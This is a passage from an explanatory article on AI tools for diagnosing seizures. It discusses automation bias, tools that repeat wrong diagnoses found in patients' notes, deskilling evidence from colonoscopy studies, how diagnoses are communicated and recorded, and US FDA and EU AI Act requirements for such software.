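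Studies in more realistic settings have had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reported signs of overreliance when physicians received suggestions while still questioning the patient. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, some doctors received a chatbot's report before the consultation. Their notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who received no report. This suggests that doctors did not copy the reports wholesale, but the comparison could miss a few patients whose diagnosis changed because of the report.

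For seizures, a tool could suggest questions at the start of the appointment, such as whether the patient's eyes were open, and give its diagnosis only after the neurologist had recorded a provisional diagnosis and a probability. If the neurologist had put the supermarket patient's chance of epilepsy at 30% and raised it to 60% after seeing the tool's answer, the record would show how much the tool had changed the neurologist's judgment. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* used a similar before-and-after design, in which 50 physicians planned the care of a patient with chest pain and then received AI advice.

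Recording both opinions would also let a hospital count how often doctors change their minds and, once the diagnosis is settled, how often they were right to do so. But a doctor who has written down a diagnosis may be reluctant to abandon it.

### When the first diagnosis is wrong

Patients who have had the wrong diagnosis for years have the most to gain from a second opinion, but their notes were written by doctors who believed that diagnosis. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. An old letter from a neurologist may therefore influence a doctor as strongly as a program does, and a tool that reads the letter may add to that influence by repeating its diagnosis.

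Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people have been diagnosed with epilepsy and 200 of them do not have the condition. A tool that uses their existing notes agrees with 95% of the correct diagnoses, but also with 80% of the wrong ones, because the notes support them. Another tool uses only a new recording and correctly classifies 85% of both those with epilepsy and those without.

| | Tool that reads the notes | Tool that sees only a new recording |
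|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the diagnosis | 920 people, 160 of them misdiagnosed (17%) | 710 people, 30 of them misdiagnosed (4%) |
| Disagrees with the diagnosis | 80 people, 40 of them misdiagnosed (50%) | 290 people, 170 of them misdiagnosed (59%) |

Before either tool gives an answer, the chance that a diagnosis is wrong is 20%. If the tool that reads the notes agrees with the diagnosis, that chance falls only to 17%, so a doctor who treated the agreement as an independent second opinion would be far too confident in the diagnosis. If the other tool agrees, the chance falls to 4%. When either tool disagrees, at least four in ten of these patients still have epilepsy, so doctors should refer them for video-EEG and not stop their medication.

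New evidence is not always independent of the old diagnosis. An EEG program may pick up the effects of the patient's anti-seizure drugs, and staff may type "known epilepsy" into the request form. A tool that reads text could avoid some of this influence if it received only a fresh account from the patient and a witness, without the diagnosis or drug list.

### Losing skill through using a tool

If doctors let a tool do part of their work, they may become worse at doing it alone. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Sánchez describes a 2025 study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without it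 in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations beforehand and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination.

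Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian study also doesn't rule out a loss of skill among experienced doctors, because the confidence interval for them includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

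Reading an EEG is also a visual search, so a similar effect is plausible, but these studies don't show how large it would be. They are even weaker evidence about taking a history, which involves choosing questions and judging the answers. EEG readers may find a decline harder to notice because they may never learn the patient's final diagnosis, whereas a laboratory can examine a removed polyp within days. If software filtered out the normal recordings, trainees would also see fewer of the harmless waves that doctors often mistake for discharges.

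A hospital could test for this by regularly giving doctors some EEGs from patients with known diagnoses to read without the software. Doctors' own impressions are not enough. In Barnett and colleagues' study, all seven readers who answered a survey felt they had become better at recognising EEG patterns after the session with AI, although nobody had told them how they had done.

### What patients hear and what stays in the record

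Explaining a functional diagnosis is part of the treatment, since some patients' seizures stop soon after the explanation. How a doctor presents a tool's answer could therefore affect how well the treatment works. A doctor can show the woman from the supermarket a video of her episode and point out her closed eyes and the normal rhythm on her EEG. If the doctor tells her only that the tool's estimate was 80%, she has no evidence to look at, and she may take it as another dismissal if she has already heard "psychogenic" as an accusation.

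This is a conjecture, because none of the studies of seizure tools described here measured how patients reacted to the software's part in their diagnosis. The closest study is *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, in which 80 psychology students played patients with stomach pain. A simulated AI diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, then changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease weeks later in the story. The scenario resembles the correction of an old epilepsy diagnosis, but the students had not spent years on the wrong drugs or been suspected of faking.

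A false alarm about epilepsy can do harm even if nobody prescribes a drug, because the disease carries stigma. Ryvlin and colleagues write that people in many communities still link it with supernatural causes, and that those who have it may lose schooling and work or be too ashamed to seek care. When researchers tested the African app for convulsive epilepsy on new participants in Kenya, its specificity was 82.4%, so it wrongly classified about 18% of the people without epilepsy as having it. A health worker using the app would do better to say "you should see a doctor about these attacks" than to name the disease.

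A tool's answer may also stay in the patient's record after the appointment. If the record says "functional seizures, 80%", emergency staff may read it as a diagnosis and delay treatment for an epileptic seizure. A later doctor may count it as a second opinion although it came from the same notes, and developers may use it as a label to train another tool. Hospitals could reduce these risks by filing the answer as a test result, with the date, the software version and the information the tool used, and by keeping the doctor's conclusion separate. If video-EEG later contradicts the answer, someone should mark it as superseded.

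### What the law requires

American law treats EEG software differently from software that reads text. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, and it must work with the kind of medical information clinicians normally discuss. It must also support the clinician's decision without driving it, and let the clinician understand the basis for its advice.

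EEG software fails the first criterion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its guidance in January 2026, and FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the rule on signals covers systems that measure continuously or nearly so. An EEG measures continuously, and MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide* lists EEG patterns among the inputs that make software a device. This is why autoSCORE needed clearance. Software that reads seizure videos would probably be a device too, since the same guide counts photographs of skin as medical images.

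A program that reads clinical notes, such as EpiScreen, could be exempt if it met the other criteria. The 2026 guidance may make this easier. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the FDA now exercises "enforcement discretion" over some software that gives a single recommendation, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the update is not a fundamental move towards deregulation. The CITI Program, which trains researchers, points out that the guidance is not binding. Tools meant for patients or caregivers generally remain devices.

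The exemption from FDA review is based on the assumption that clinicians can judge a recommendation for themselves if they can see the basis for it. The experiments with biased models and flawed advice give little support for that assumption. A program that repeats diagnoses from the notes could reach clinics without review because it displays the sentences it relied on, even if doctors cannot tell from those sentences when it is wrong.

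In the European Union, the AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it, and it specifically mentions automation bias. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original date for medical devices was 2 August 2027. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, written before the final text, medical devices were expected to remain subject to both the AI Act and the existing device rules, while machinery received an exemption.

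Both systems leave the final decision with a person. Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A neurologist should therefore record a clinical reason for accepting or rejecting a tool's answer, such as "eyes closed throughout on video".

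A doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot detect some of a tool's failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Only the hospital or the manufacturer has enough data to find such a problem. For a seizure tool, they would need to regularly compare its answers with the diagnoses that video-EEG and follow-up later establish.
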